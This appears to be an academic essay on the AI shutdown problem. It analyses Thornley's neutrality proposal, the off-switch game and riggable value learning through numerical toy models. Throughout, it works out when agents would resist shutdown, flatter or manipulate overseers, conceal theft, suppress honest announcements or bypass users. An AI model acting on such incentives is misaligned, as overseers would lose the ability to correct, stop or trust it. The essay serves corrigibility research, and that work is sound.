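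An agent that does commit itself will choose the cheapest method, which Thornley expects to be one the overseers can easily notice. In his example, the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. It builds the robot openly, because the saving leaves it better off in the longer runs and it gives no weight to the higher risk of immediate shutdown. The overseers then see the robot and shut the agent down.

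This argument works if hiding the robot has some downside for the agent and overseers would shut the agent down if they found the robot. If they would instead remove the robot and let the agent continue, the agent benefits from hiding it in a three-step run, which is worth 3.33 with the robot and 2.5 without. Overseers can remove that incentive by always shutting down an agent they catch doing this. They have less control over how visible the easiest method is. A few lines in a large piece of code may escape notice even if the agent made no effort to hide them.

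If the commitment that sacrifices the least is hard to spot, Thornley expects it to be fairly harmless, because the agent will shut itself down immediately after all but the very best news. Immediate shutdown suits bad news because a run that ends before anything happens is worth the same whatever the news was. In the robot case, the two-step run serves the same purpose because it earns $2 after either result.

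The numbers support his claim here. If a device always shuts the agent down after two steps when the coin lands heads, every three-step run follows tails and is worth $5. A robot that resists shutdown after tails can't raise that value, so the agent has no reason to pay for one. But this agent reaches its third step only 10% of the time, and if the jackpot were rarer, it would hardly ever keep working. The commitment is also harmless only if the agent can switch itself off cleanly. If it can't, it has the motive described earlier under utility indifference to do damage after bad news so that its overseers will shut it down.

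### Surviving as evidence of power

Thornley's argument that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting makes the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. This assumption can fail by accident. A paperclip agent might build its factory over the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, not because it wants to keep its overseers away from the button. Thornley's remedy is to have several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

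A case he calls Evidence of Power is harder to dismiss. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, as in the example from the first section. If it resists, it makes none in the first step. But it takes survival after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, so it expects to make 10 in the second step.

| | Short run | Long run | Probability of a long run |
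|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |

Neutrality does not settle the choice, because allowing is better if the run is short and resisting is better if it is long. Under Neutrality+ with equal scales, allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

Putting less weight on the long run doesn't fix the design, because any weight high enough to make the agent invest in the earlier example also makes it resist here. The agent resists whenever the weight is above one eighth, and it gave up $1 now for $3 later only if the weight was above one third.

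The 10 is an assumption, and it is much larger than the 2 paperclips the agent expects to make in the second step if it allows shutdown and survives. A small model gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that it would make 10 paperclips in a second step if strong and 2 if weak. If it allows shutdown, it has a 10% chance of a second step in both cases. If it resists, it has a 90% chance if it is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak.

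Surviving after allowing shutdown gives the agent no evidence about its strength, so it expects 6 paperclips in the second step and 7 in total. After resisting and surviving, it is 90% sure that it is strong, and it expects 9.2. With equal weights, allowing scores (1 + 7) / 2 = 4 and resisting scores (0 + 9.2) / 2 = 4.6. The agent still resists, though its incentive to do so is much weaker than in the original case.

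Thornley replies that this kind of evidence matters less as an agent learns about itself, while resistance always uses up resources. The model supports this reply. If the agent starts out 95% sure it is strong, a long run is worth 10.6 after allowing shutdown and about 9.95 after resisting, so allowing shutdown is better at both lengths. By the same reasoning, the danger is greatest in a new agent that doesn't yet know what it can do.

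He also notes that surviving after allowing shutdown is good news of another kind, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this effect to be stronger, because agents will probably be less sure about people than about their own power. He may be right, but then the agent allows shutdown partly because of what its survival would show, so its good behaviour depends on which piece of news happens to be better.

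Another reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. In Thornley's version, the agent expects 11 paperclips in a long run if it barely resists and 10 if it allows shutdown, but barely resisting raises its chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The agent prefers the feeble attempt, even though it will almost certainly make no difference to whether the agent is shut down.

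However, survival is informative to the extent that a strong agent is more likely to survive than a weak one. If a low-effort trick usually works for a strong agent and never works for a weak one, its success is excellent evidence of strength, but the trick is also effective resistance. An agent looking for the most informative test has no reason to avoid it.

People can also give agents more reason not to resist. Thornley suggests training agents to dislike resisting, even if the dislike is weak and patchy, and promising to stop trading with any agent caught doing it. In the original Evidence of Power case with equal scales, the penalty would have to exceed 3 paperclips at each length, three times what the agent makes in its first step. In the milder model, a penalty above 0.6 is enough.

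### Imposing the length from outside

The robot and the resistance both pay because the agent conditions on the length of its run. An agent could intervene on the length instead, as some of the earlier designs did with the button. Its score for an action would be:

score of action *a* = sum over lengths *l* of w(*l*) × E[value | *a*, do(*l*)]

Carey and Everitt (2023) give the standard definition of do(...) in *Human Control*. A structural causal model contains a function for each variable that sets the variable's value from its causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable replaces its function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Here the agent replaces whatever normally decides its shutdown time, including its overseers, its robot and the coin, with a fixed number of steps.

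In the robot case, imposing a third step doesn't change the coin's probabilities. The run is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 with or without the robot, and a two-step run is still worth 2, so the agent won't use the robot if doing so loses it any value. The same is true of the device that shuts the agent down after heads.

For Evidence of Power, let *m* be the number of paperclips that the agent, before learning anything from surviving, expects to make in a second step. An imposed second step is not evidence of power, so allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 1 + *m* in a long one, while resisting is worth 0 in a short run and *m* in a long one. Allowing shutdown is therefore worth 1 more at both lengths, whatever *m* is, as long as resisting doesn't itself make the agent more productive.

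| | Shorter run | Longer run, conditioning | Longer run, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot case: don't interfere | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Robot case: build the robot | 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Robot case: device that usually shuts the agent down after heads | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Power model: allow shutdown | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Power model: resist | 0 | 9.2 | 6 |

The forum post *a shutdown problem proposal* uses interventions on a shutdown button in much the same way. Someone defending the proposal in the comments explains that such an agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press, so it has no reason to build one. They accept that the agent probably inherits the usual difficulties of causal decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem.

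To intervene, an agent needs a causal model as well as the preferences that Thornley proposes to train. The model must treat the agent's shutdown time as a separate variable with the right causes and effects. POST and Neutrality don't supply this model, because they govern choices between lotteries, and the value of a lottery at a given length is already a conditional expectation.

An agent that gets the direction of causation wrong loses the protection. Suppose an agent trades in a market that works like the coin, and learns from past runs that long runs and good markets go together in the proportions of the robot case. If it concludes that a long run causes a good market, then imposing a third step makes it expect a better market. The scores go back to 2.5 and 3.33, and it builds the robot. Records of past runs may not reveal the mistake, because the correlation fits both a model in which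 the market affects shutdown and one in which shutdown affects the market.

If its overseers want to stop it, the agent also has to imagine a strange situation in which it runs for a long time because their order never takes effect, and then work out what they would do next. That can give it new reasons to keep them happy.

In the report case, suppose that reassured overseers really do allow a long run 90% of the time and alarmed overseers 10% of the time. Suppose also that alarmed overseers cut the agent's computing budget, which lowers the value of a long run. An agent that conditions on a long run after an honest report assigns probability 0.9 to its overseers having been reassured. Flattery would raise that to about 0.99. The agent therefore considers the budget cut unlikely either way, and with equal weights it flatters only if the cut would lower the value of a long run by more than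 about 4.6.

An agent that intervenes does not make this inference. It imagines a long run in which an honest report has alarmed the overseers half the time and a flattering one has alarmed them a tenth of the time. It flatters if it would lose more than 1 from the budget cut. Neither agent is trying to change its shutdown time. Fixed weights cover only shutdown, and overseers can reward or punish reports in other ways.

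Even with a perfect causal model, the agent has no reason to keep its overseers informed. Carey and Everitt discuss a similar rule, causal indifference, which intervenes on the overseers' instruction to shut down. They find that it makes an agent prepare for every instruction and avoid building helpers that would ignore one, but doesn't make it inform people properly. In the report case, suppose that writing the honest report takes 0.1 of effort and the agent may send nothing. If the two lengths are weighted equally, sending nothing scores 2.1 and sending the honest report scores 2.0, whether the agent conditions or intervenes. Carey and Everitt therefore separately require the agent to ensure that its overseers ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue looks worse than stopping it.

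## The case for letting the agent learn when it will be shut down

A fixed-weight agent plans the same way whether or not its overseers have just told it that they will switch it off tonight. This keeps it from manipulating what they tell it, but it also means the agent can waste work and the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it from doing harm.

### Plans that depend on timing

In an example Thornley calls "Exploit or Invest", an agent chooses between $1 now and $3 at the next step. Investing pays only if the agent is still running at the next step, so a fixed-weight agent invests only if it gives the longer run a weight above one third.

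Suppose the designers expect early shutdown in 1% of runs and put a weight of 0.99 on the long run. Before the agent's first step, its overseers announce that they will switch it off right after that step, and such announcements are right 95% of the time. Investing is now worth only 0.05 × 3 = $0.15 on average. The agent still values it at 0.99 × 3 = $2.97, so it invests.

Thornley objects that agents built with utility indifference invest for the long term even when shutdown is almost certain to come first. The same objection applies to his own agents if the warning of shutdown arrives after their designers have set the weights.

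Overseers can sometimes avoid this by telling the agent that money arriving after today is no use to them. An agent that cares about its user's wishes will then see no value in investing, even if it runs for a long time, and will take the dollar under any weights. But that claim is often untrue, because the overseers would be glad of the $3 if they cancelled the shutdown.

### Theft that leads to shutdown

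Thornley's Work or Steal case shows a more serious problem. At the first step, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, it will probably be shut down before the second step, when it would otherwise earn another $100.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Total in a short run | $1 | $2 |
| Total in a long run | $101 | $102 |
| Probability of a long run | 0.99 | 0.01 |
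| Average earnings | $100 | $3 |
| Score with weight w on the long run | 1 + 100w | 2 + 100w |

Stealing scores 1 more than working whatever w is, so a neutral agent steals. It gives up about $97 of its user's expected earnings to gain $1 at each length.

Some performance measures would not show this loss. According to Thorstad, the "Usefulness" score that Cullen and colleagues give their agents compares what an agent collects in a run with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Stealing is the best policy at both lengths here, so it gets a perfect score of 1, while working gets about 0.985. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. He calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and points out that it has no upper limit, since a longer run could be worth any amount.

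Work or Steal closely resembles Thorstad's tax-dodger comparison. Thorstad says that jail is correlated with not paying taxes, but evasion also causes jail, just as theft causes shutdown in Work or Steal. A causal decision theorist would ignore a mere correlation, but would still pay because evasion causes jail.

Thornley can still answer that his agent, unlike the taxpayer, has no preference between the two outcomes. But its user prefers $101 to $2, and the agent is supposed to work for the user.

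Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a drawback, but replies that any agent not fully aligned with people will sometimes do things they dislike, and that this agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about avoiding illegal acts. If retraining lowers the value of theft by 2 units, stealing is worth 0 in a short run and 100 in a long one. Working is worth more in both, so the agent works. Designers would have to get the agent's neutrality right the first time, but they could correct its other preferences by trial and error.

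This is a good reply for harms that people notice and can undo, but a weaker one for untraced theft or permanent damage. The penalty also has to grow with the amount the agent could gain. If the agent could steal $50 instead of $2, a penalty of 2 would no longer be enough. The prospect of losing the next $100 would deter an ordinary maximiser from any theft of less than $99, even if its designers had never thought to penalise theft.

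### A request to stop as a warning

Thorstad's point that a shutdown request is a warning is part of his reply to a theorem from Thornley's earlier work. The theorem is about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent a press. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it expects to do better by staying on. One condition is that having interfered with the button doesn't matter to the agent in itself.

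Thorstad adds a step in which a human can first ask the agent to shut down. He says his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice in a similar way. If the agent cares about respecting people's requests, Thornley's condition fails. Even if the condition holds, the agent might conclude that people have seen a danger it has missed, and no longer expect to do better by staying on.

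The second possibility comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. A rational human will switch it off only if the action would be bad for them. The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, and does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

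Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

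Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision with a bolt of lightning. Suppose lightning, instead of Alice, stops 40% of bookings. It is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one, so waiting to see whether it strikes is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Rob does better to book at once. Alice is equally likely to stop him, but Rob can learn something about the hotel from her refusal, which he can't from a lightning strike.

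They also derive a formula that separates these effects, for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the action's average value and σ² is its variance. The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on the action's value, and it disappears if the robot is already certain of that value or the human's choices are unrelated to it. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly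 proves that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Neth objects that even a small chance of misunderstanding can undo the result. Suppose Rob is more optimistic and thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But Alice might mishear the question, lie, or not know what she wants. If the chance of a wrong answer is *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which is less than 40 once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book even after hearing her say no, because he would still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her.

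Rob is willing to listen in this case, but he won't commit to following the answer. Neth adds that some agents might not even want to listen. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases sometimes avoid free information because it could mislead them, and so do some agents that doubt they will update correctly. So whether an agent defers depends on its starting beliefs about what people want. Those beliefs are probably as hard for designers to specify as the agent's goals, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers that problem.

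An agent can also have good reason not to ask when it knows things its overseers don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. Code for the new system crashes the old one and scores -5, while code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one and scores -1. Code that matches the system scores 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, they average at most 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, they average 1.75. The best plan sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Garber and colleagues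 also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

These objections show only that an agent can have reasons to override shutdown requests, not that the requests carry no information. A neutral agent's willingness to allow shutdown doesn't depend on trusting its overseers' judgement. It won't give up anything to resist a request, even if it is sure the overseers are wrong.

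Thorstad's argument also depends on the agent caring about the harm that people fear. He thinks there is a large gap between an imperfectly aligned agent and one that cares so little that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This seems a fair criticism of treating the theorem as proof of danger. But Thornley intends neutrality as a backup in case other attempts to make an agent care have failed. A paperclip agent would learn from the warning only that people dislike its plans.

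### Evidence about timing and evidence about stakes

A fixed-weight agent can still heed the warning in a request, because evidence about what is at stake and evidence about timing enter its score in different places:

score of action *a* after message *m* = sum over lengths *l* of w(*l*) × E[value | *a*, *l*, *m*]

The message can change the expected value at every length, but it can't change w(*l*).

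Suppose an agent is about to release a software update that is worth 10 if it is sound and −100 if it has a serious flaw. The agent puts the chance of a flaw at 1%, so it expects a release to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Holding the update back for checks is worth 5. For simplicity, these values don't depend on how long the agent runs.

The overseers then ask the agent to shut down, a request it judges 20 times as likely if the update is flawed than if it is not. The chance of a flaw rises to about 17%, and the expected value of a release falls to about −8.5, so the agent holds the update back under any weights. If it had instead received a notice of routine maintenance, which is equally likely whether or not the update is flawed, the expected value of a release would still be 8.9. Nobody has to sort the messages into two kinds beforehand, because the agent works out what each one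 implies about the update.

Most of Thorstad's point about warnings therefore still holds with fixed weights, but an agent with fixed weights won't go to any trouble to bring about shutdown. Suppose an agent discovers that it is corrupting a database, which loses 1 unit of utility for every step it runs. All it can do is alert its overseers so that they shut it down, and raising the alarm loses 0.1 units. For a run of any given length, the alarm loses an extra 0.1 and prevents none of the damage, so the agent stays silent. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem requires that agents don't try to cause shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement because he thinks an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage a shutdown request.

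### Deterring theft without rewarding flattery

The agent in Exploit or Invest would avoid wasting its work if it could update on an announcement that would have come regardless of what it did. Updating deters theft only if the agent expects a lower weight on the long run if it steals than if it works. In Work or Steal, a difference of just over 0.01 is enough, because the long run is worth an extra $100.

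The same kind of response makes flattery the better choice in the report case. A flattering report reduces the value of a run by 0.2 at each length, and a long run is worth 2 more than a short one, so flattery is better if it raises the average weight on the long run by more than 0.1. Flattery raises that weight by 0.32 for the agent that learns from its overseers' reactions.

The threat of shutdown doesn't reliably prevent theft either, because an agent that responds to it also has a reason to avoid getting caught. Suppose the agent in Work or Steal can spend $0.50 to hide the theft, which brings the chance of early shutdown back to 1%. Hidden theft then earns $1.50 in a short run and $101.50 in a long one, or $100.50 on average, compared with $100 for honest work. An ordinary maximiser therefore steals and hides the theft. A fixed-weight agent steals openly, because hiding the theft would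 cost it $0.50 whether the run is short or long.

Designers might want weights that fall after theft but don't rise after flattery or a successful cover-up. To get them, they would have to specify which ways of staying in operation are legitimate, and fixed weights were meant to make that unnecessary.

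## How updating rewards the agent for shaping the evidence

If an agent updates its length weights on evidence about its overseers, the weights will change during the run. The agent could score a plan by the weights it will have after seeing the evidence, or by its current weights, treating the change as a fact about how it will behave later. Either way, it can gain by tampering with the evidence, though for different reasons.

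### Shifting the weights

Scoring by later weights makes flattery attractive in the report case. The weight on the long run moves to 0.9 after reassurance and 0.1 after alarm. After an honest report it averages 0.5, so honesty scores 2.0, as it does with fixed weights. After a flattering report the weight averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so flattery scores 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 2.8 = 2.44. The agent therefore flatters, even though flattery scores 0.2 less than honesty whether the run is short or long.

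Before subtracting that 0.2, the gain from flattery is a product of three numbers:

gain = change in the chance of reassurance × swing in the weight × extra value of a long run

gain = 0.4 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.64

The agent would flatter its overseers whenever doing so meant a loss of less than 0.64 at each run length. This threshold is lower if the overseers are harder to charm or the agent reacts less strongly to them, and it rises with the stakes. If a long run were worth 30 instead of 3, the agent would accept a loss of up to 9.28 at each length.

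An ordinary expected-utility maximiser arrives at the same scores if the learned weights are accurate, meaning that reassured overseers allow a long run 90% of the time and alarmed ones 10% of the time. The probability of a long run is then 0.5 after an honest report and 0.82 after a flattering one. Full updating therefore turns w(*l*) back into P(*l* | *a*), the factor that fixed weights were meant to replace, and restores the original incentive.

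An agent with learned weights can even be worse than the maximiser. Suppose a contract sets the shutdown date, and the overseers' feelings about the report have no effect on it. A maximiser that knows this scores honesty at 2.0 and flattery at 1.8, so it is honest. But if the designers' rule still sets the weight to 0.9 after reassurance, the learning agent scores flattery at 2.44. It therefore manipulates its overseers to raise a number in its own planning, even though this does not make the run longer.

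### Disagreeing with a later self

Scoring by present weights removes the incentive to shape the evidence in the report case. The agent has no decisions left after the overseers react, so it applies its present weights to both reports and chooses the honest one, as a fixed-weight agent would. Problems arise when the agent still has a choice to make after its weights have changed.

In Exploit or Invest, the agent chooses between $1 now and $3 at the next step, and it starts with equal weights on the short and long runs. Before it chooses, its overseers honestly announce whether they expect to keep it on. The announcement is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming. If it is reassuring, the agent raises its weight on the long run to 0.9 and invests, because investing scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it is alarming, the agent lowers that weight to 0.1 and takes the dollar, because investing scores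 only 0.3.

By the equal weights of the agent's present self, investing is worth 1.5 and taking the dollar is worth 1, whatever the overseers announce. Without an announcement, the agent would invest and score 1.5. With one, its successor will invest half the time and take the dollar half the time, which the present self scores at 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. The present self will therefore give up as much as 0.25 to block the announcement or to make sure that it is reassuring. Flattery that raises the chance of reassurance from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the report case, is worth up to 0.2 to this agent.

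The agent wants evidence that will lead its successor to carry out its present plan, and that evidence isn't always reassuring. For example, an agent that currently gives the long run a weight of only 0.2 scores investing at 0.6 and prefers the dollar. If a reassuring message would make its successor invest, the agent has a reason to make its overseers sound alarmed.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general form of this conflict. An agent that learns its values over time has a motive to manipulate the learning when its current values conflict with those it would learn later.

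The present self in this example plans by backward induction, predicting what it will choose later and using that prediction to decide what to do now. Thorstad lists backward induction among the assumptions of Thornley's earlier shutdown theorem and notes that some authors reject it as a principle for making choices over time. An alternative is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley recommends it for a different purpose, to protect agents with incomplete preferences from trades that leave them worse off. A resolute agent would decide to invest, hear the alarming announcement and invest anyway. It would have no reason to block the announcement, but only because the updated weights would no longer affect what it does, so for practical purposes its weights would be fixed.

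### When free evidence is worth having

Most people would be glad of an honest announcement about whether an investment will have time to pay off. The present self isn't, because it applies equal weights after every announcement, as if the announcement had nothing to do with the length of the run. Suppose the agent instead starts with one joint prior over lengths and announcements:

| | Reassuring announcement | Alarming announcement |
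|---|---|---|
| Long run | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Short run | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two lengths still have weights of 0.5 each, and updating on an announcement still changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, but the present self now expects its successor to invest mostly when the run will be long. Following the announcement earns $3 with weight 0.45, nothing with weight 0.05 and $1 with weight 0.5, for a score of 1.85. Without the announcement, its best score is 1.5, so the agent would pay up to $0.35 to hear it.

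This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In the version that Neth gives, an agent can either choose an act now or observe a signal *e* for free and then choose:

sum over signals *e* of P(*e*) × (best expected value given *e*) ≥ best expected value now

The act that looks best now will still be available after each signal, so picking the best act for each signal does at least as well on average as choosing now. Here the left side is 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.85 and the right side is 1.5. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a version of the same result and interprets it as meaning that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. The agent that blocks the announcement doesn't trust its better-informed successor, because it doesn't regard what its successor learns as information about the length.

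The theorem has conditions, and shutdown strains most of them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list three:

- The agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.
- It must be dynamically consistent, so that its later selves carry out the plans its present self would make.
- Its prior probabilities must be well behaved, adding up to one in the usual way even over infinitely many possibilities.

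The agent that blocks the announcement fails the second condition. An ordinary maximiser in the report case fails the first, because it is uncertain how long it will run and its report helps determine that.

Good also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth's self-doubting agents lack this certainty, so they can refuse free information. Neth thinks that capable agents will have such doubts, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and even approximating it is hard. An agent that doubts its own updating might avoid evidence about its overseers even if it doesn't object to its successor's weights.

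In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Their advice fits a fixed-weight agent in Exploit or Invest. The agent loses nothing by reading the announcement, but it also gains nothing, because it invests regardless of what the announcement says.

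The agent's incentives also depend on whether it conditions or intervenes on the length of its run. A planner that conditions on a long run expects a reassuring announcement 90% of the time, so with equal weights it scores its successor's choices at 1.85. For a planner that intervenes on the length, the announcement carries no information about the length, and the score is 1.25. Intervening removed the reason to build a robot that resists shutdown after good news. But if the agent's weights will later respond to announcements, intervening also gives it a reason to suppress honest announcements.

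### Managing the news while the average stays put

An agent can gain from its overseers' reactions without making reassurance more common. Suppose a long run is worth 5 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while a short run is worth 1 either way. The coin lands at the same moment as the overseers react, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. If the reaction is independent of the coin, the average weight on the long run is 0.5, a long run is worth 3 on average, and the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0.

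Before the toss, the agent can set up a status page that shows the overseers good figures after heads and worrying ones after tails. The overseers are still reassured half the time. After heads, the agent's weight on the long run is 0.9 and it scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. After tails, every run is worth 1. The average is 2.8, so the agent would give up as much as 0.8 of its score to have the status page.

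The score divides into parts that show where the 0.8 comes from:

score = value of a short run + average weight × average extra value of a long run + covariance

score = 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.8

The covariance measures how far the weight and the extra value rise and fall together. With the status page, the weight is 0.4 above its average exactly when the extra value of a long run is 2 above its average, and 0.4 below when the extra value is 2 below. The covariance is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Flattery in the report case works by changing the average weight. The status page doesn't change that average, so an auditor who counted how often the agent reassures its overseers would find nothing odd.

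The reaction makes the world better only if it changes how long the agent runs. If reassured overseers let the agent run for longer, its long runs come when they are most valuable, and the actual average value rises to 2.8. If a contract fixes the shutdown date, the average value stays at 2.0 and the apparent gain is managed news, as it was with the coin and the arm.

Fixed weights don't solve this by themselves. If the reaction affects shutdown, nine in ten long runs will follow heads, so a fixed-weight agent that conditions on length expects a long run to be worth 4.6 and also scores the status page at 2.8. Thornley's defence was that such an agent has no incentive to interfere once it has seen the news, but an updating agent that scores by its later weights still does. If it sees heads before it writes its report, each 0.1 increase in the probability of reassurance is worth 0.1 × 0.8 ×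 4 = 0.32, and it needs no robot or advance commitment to pursue that gain.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The general theory of these incentives comes from work on agents that learn what to value while they act. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is the right one. A learning process gives each reward function a probability, based on everything the agent has done and seen. The agent then chooses its actions to maximise

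expected value = sum over histories *h* of P(*h* | plan) × sum over reward functions *R* of P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*)

Length weights fit this scheme if we treat "value if the run is short" and "value if the run is long" as the candidate reward functions. The learned weights are then the probabilities P(*R* | *h*). Like the flattering agent, the formula scores plans by the weights the agent would have later.

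Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the child accepts the first parent's answer. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is *riggable* because its expected result depends on what the learner does.

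A process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same for every plan, from every point the agent could reach. The weights then form what mathematicians call a martingale. For every history *h* and every action *a*,

w(*l* | *h*) = sum over observations *o* of P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × w(*l* | *h*, *a*, *o*)

Today's weight must equal the average of tomorrow's possible weights, whichever action the agent takes. The report case breaks this rule because the average is 0.5 after honesty and 0.82 after flattery.

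An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter standard. The right reward function has to be a fact about the environment that the agent can't change, and learning has to consist of working out which environment it is in:

w(*l* | *h*) = sum over environments *m* of P(*l* | *m*) × P(*m* | *h*)

If the parents are certain to agree on a career but the child doesn't know which one, asking either parent reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the process is unriggable, since the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines which career is right.

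Riggable learning can make an agent choose a plan that is worse under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues say that a plan *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other plan is guaranteed to do better on all of those functions, however events turn out. In their example, the mother says banker, the father says doctor, and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it would then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Flattery in the report case is the same kind of mistake.

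They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, and that for any riggable process, some reassignment of reward functions to its conclusions makes the best plan do so. A riggable process can therefore look harmless just because the current stakes are low. If flattery lost the agent 0.7 instead of 0.2, the agent would be honest, since the gain is only 0.64. If a long run then became worth 10, the gain would rise to 0.32 × 9 = 2.88 and the agent would flatter.

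The guarantee for unriggable processes rules out only a sacrifice with certainty, where a plan's best possible outcome is worse than the other plan's worst. Suppose the status page lowers the value of every run by 0.5, whatever the run's length and however the coin lands. A long run after heads with the page is worth 4.5, and a long run after tails without it is worth 1, so the outcomes overlap and the theorem doesn't rule out choosing the page. The agent chooses it because 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 is still more than 2.0.

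The same paper illustrates the problem with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. A white win and a black win each still have a one-half probability of being the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and loses deliberately.

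The forum post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* lists other things an agent could do without biasing the average result. The agent could ask its human overseers a question casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires them to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one.

In Exploit or Invest, an agent that takes every answer at face value gains, by its own estimate, from randomly rewiring its overseers. Half the time its weight on the long run rises to 0.9 and it invests, expecting $2.70. Half the time the weight falls to 0.1 and it takes the dollar. The average is $1.85, against $1.50 for investing without an answer, so the agent would pay up to $0.35 for overseers whose answers are random. Because those answers are unrelated to the real length of the run, its user would actually earn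 only $1.25 on average.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if the range of possible environments is wide enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the counterpart can give a reward negative weight. In the independent parents example, the counterpart for a world where both say banker is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. If the same weights applied to run lengths, the agent would want runs of the length weighted −0.5 to go badly.

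Negative weights also occur in their arithmetic method for making any process unriggable. The method corrects the result of each action so that the average matches what a default plan would have produced. With the honest report as the default, flattery raises the average weight on the long run by 0.32, so the method subtracts 0.32 from that weight after a flattering report. The weight is then 0.58 if the overseers are reassured and −0.22 if they are alarmed. This returns the average to 0.5, so the agent no longer gains by flattering. But an agent that has flattered its overseers and alarmed them anyway now gains 0.22 for each unit of long-run value it destroys.

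### Treating the length as already settled

A more natural way to get unriggable weights is for the agent to treat the length of its run as a fact settled before it started, and the overseers' reaction as evidence about that fact. When the agent updates on the reaction, it accounts for how its own actions influenced that reaction.

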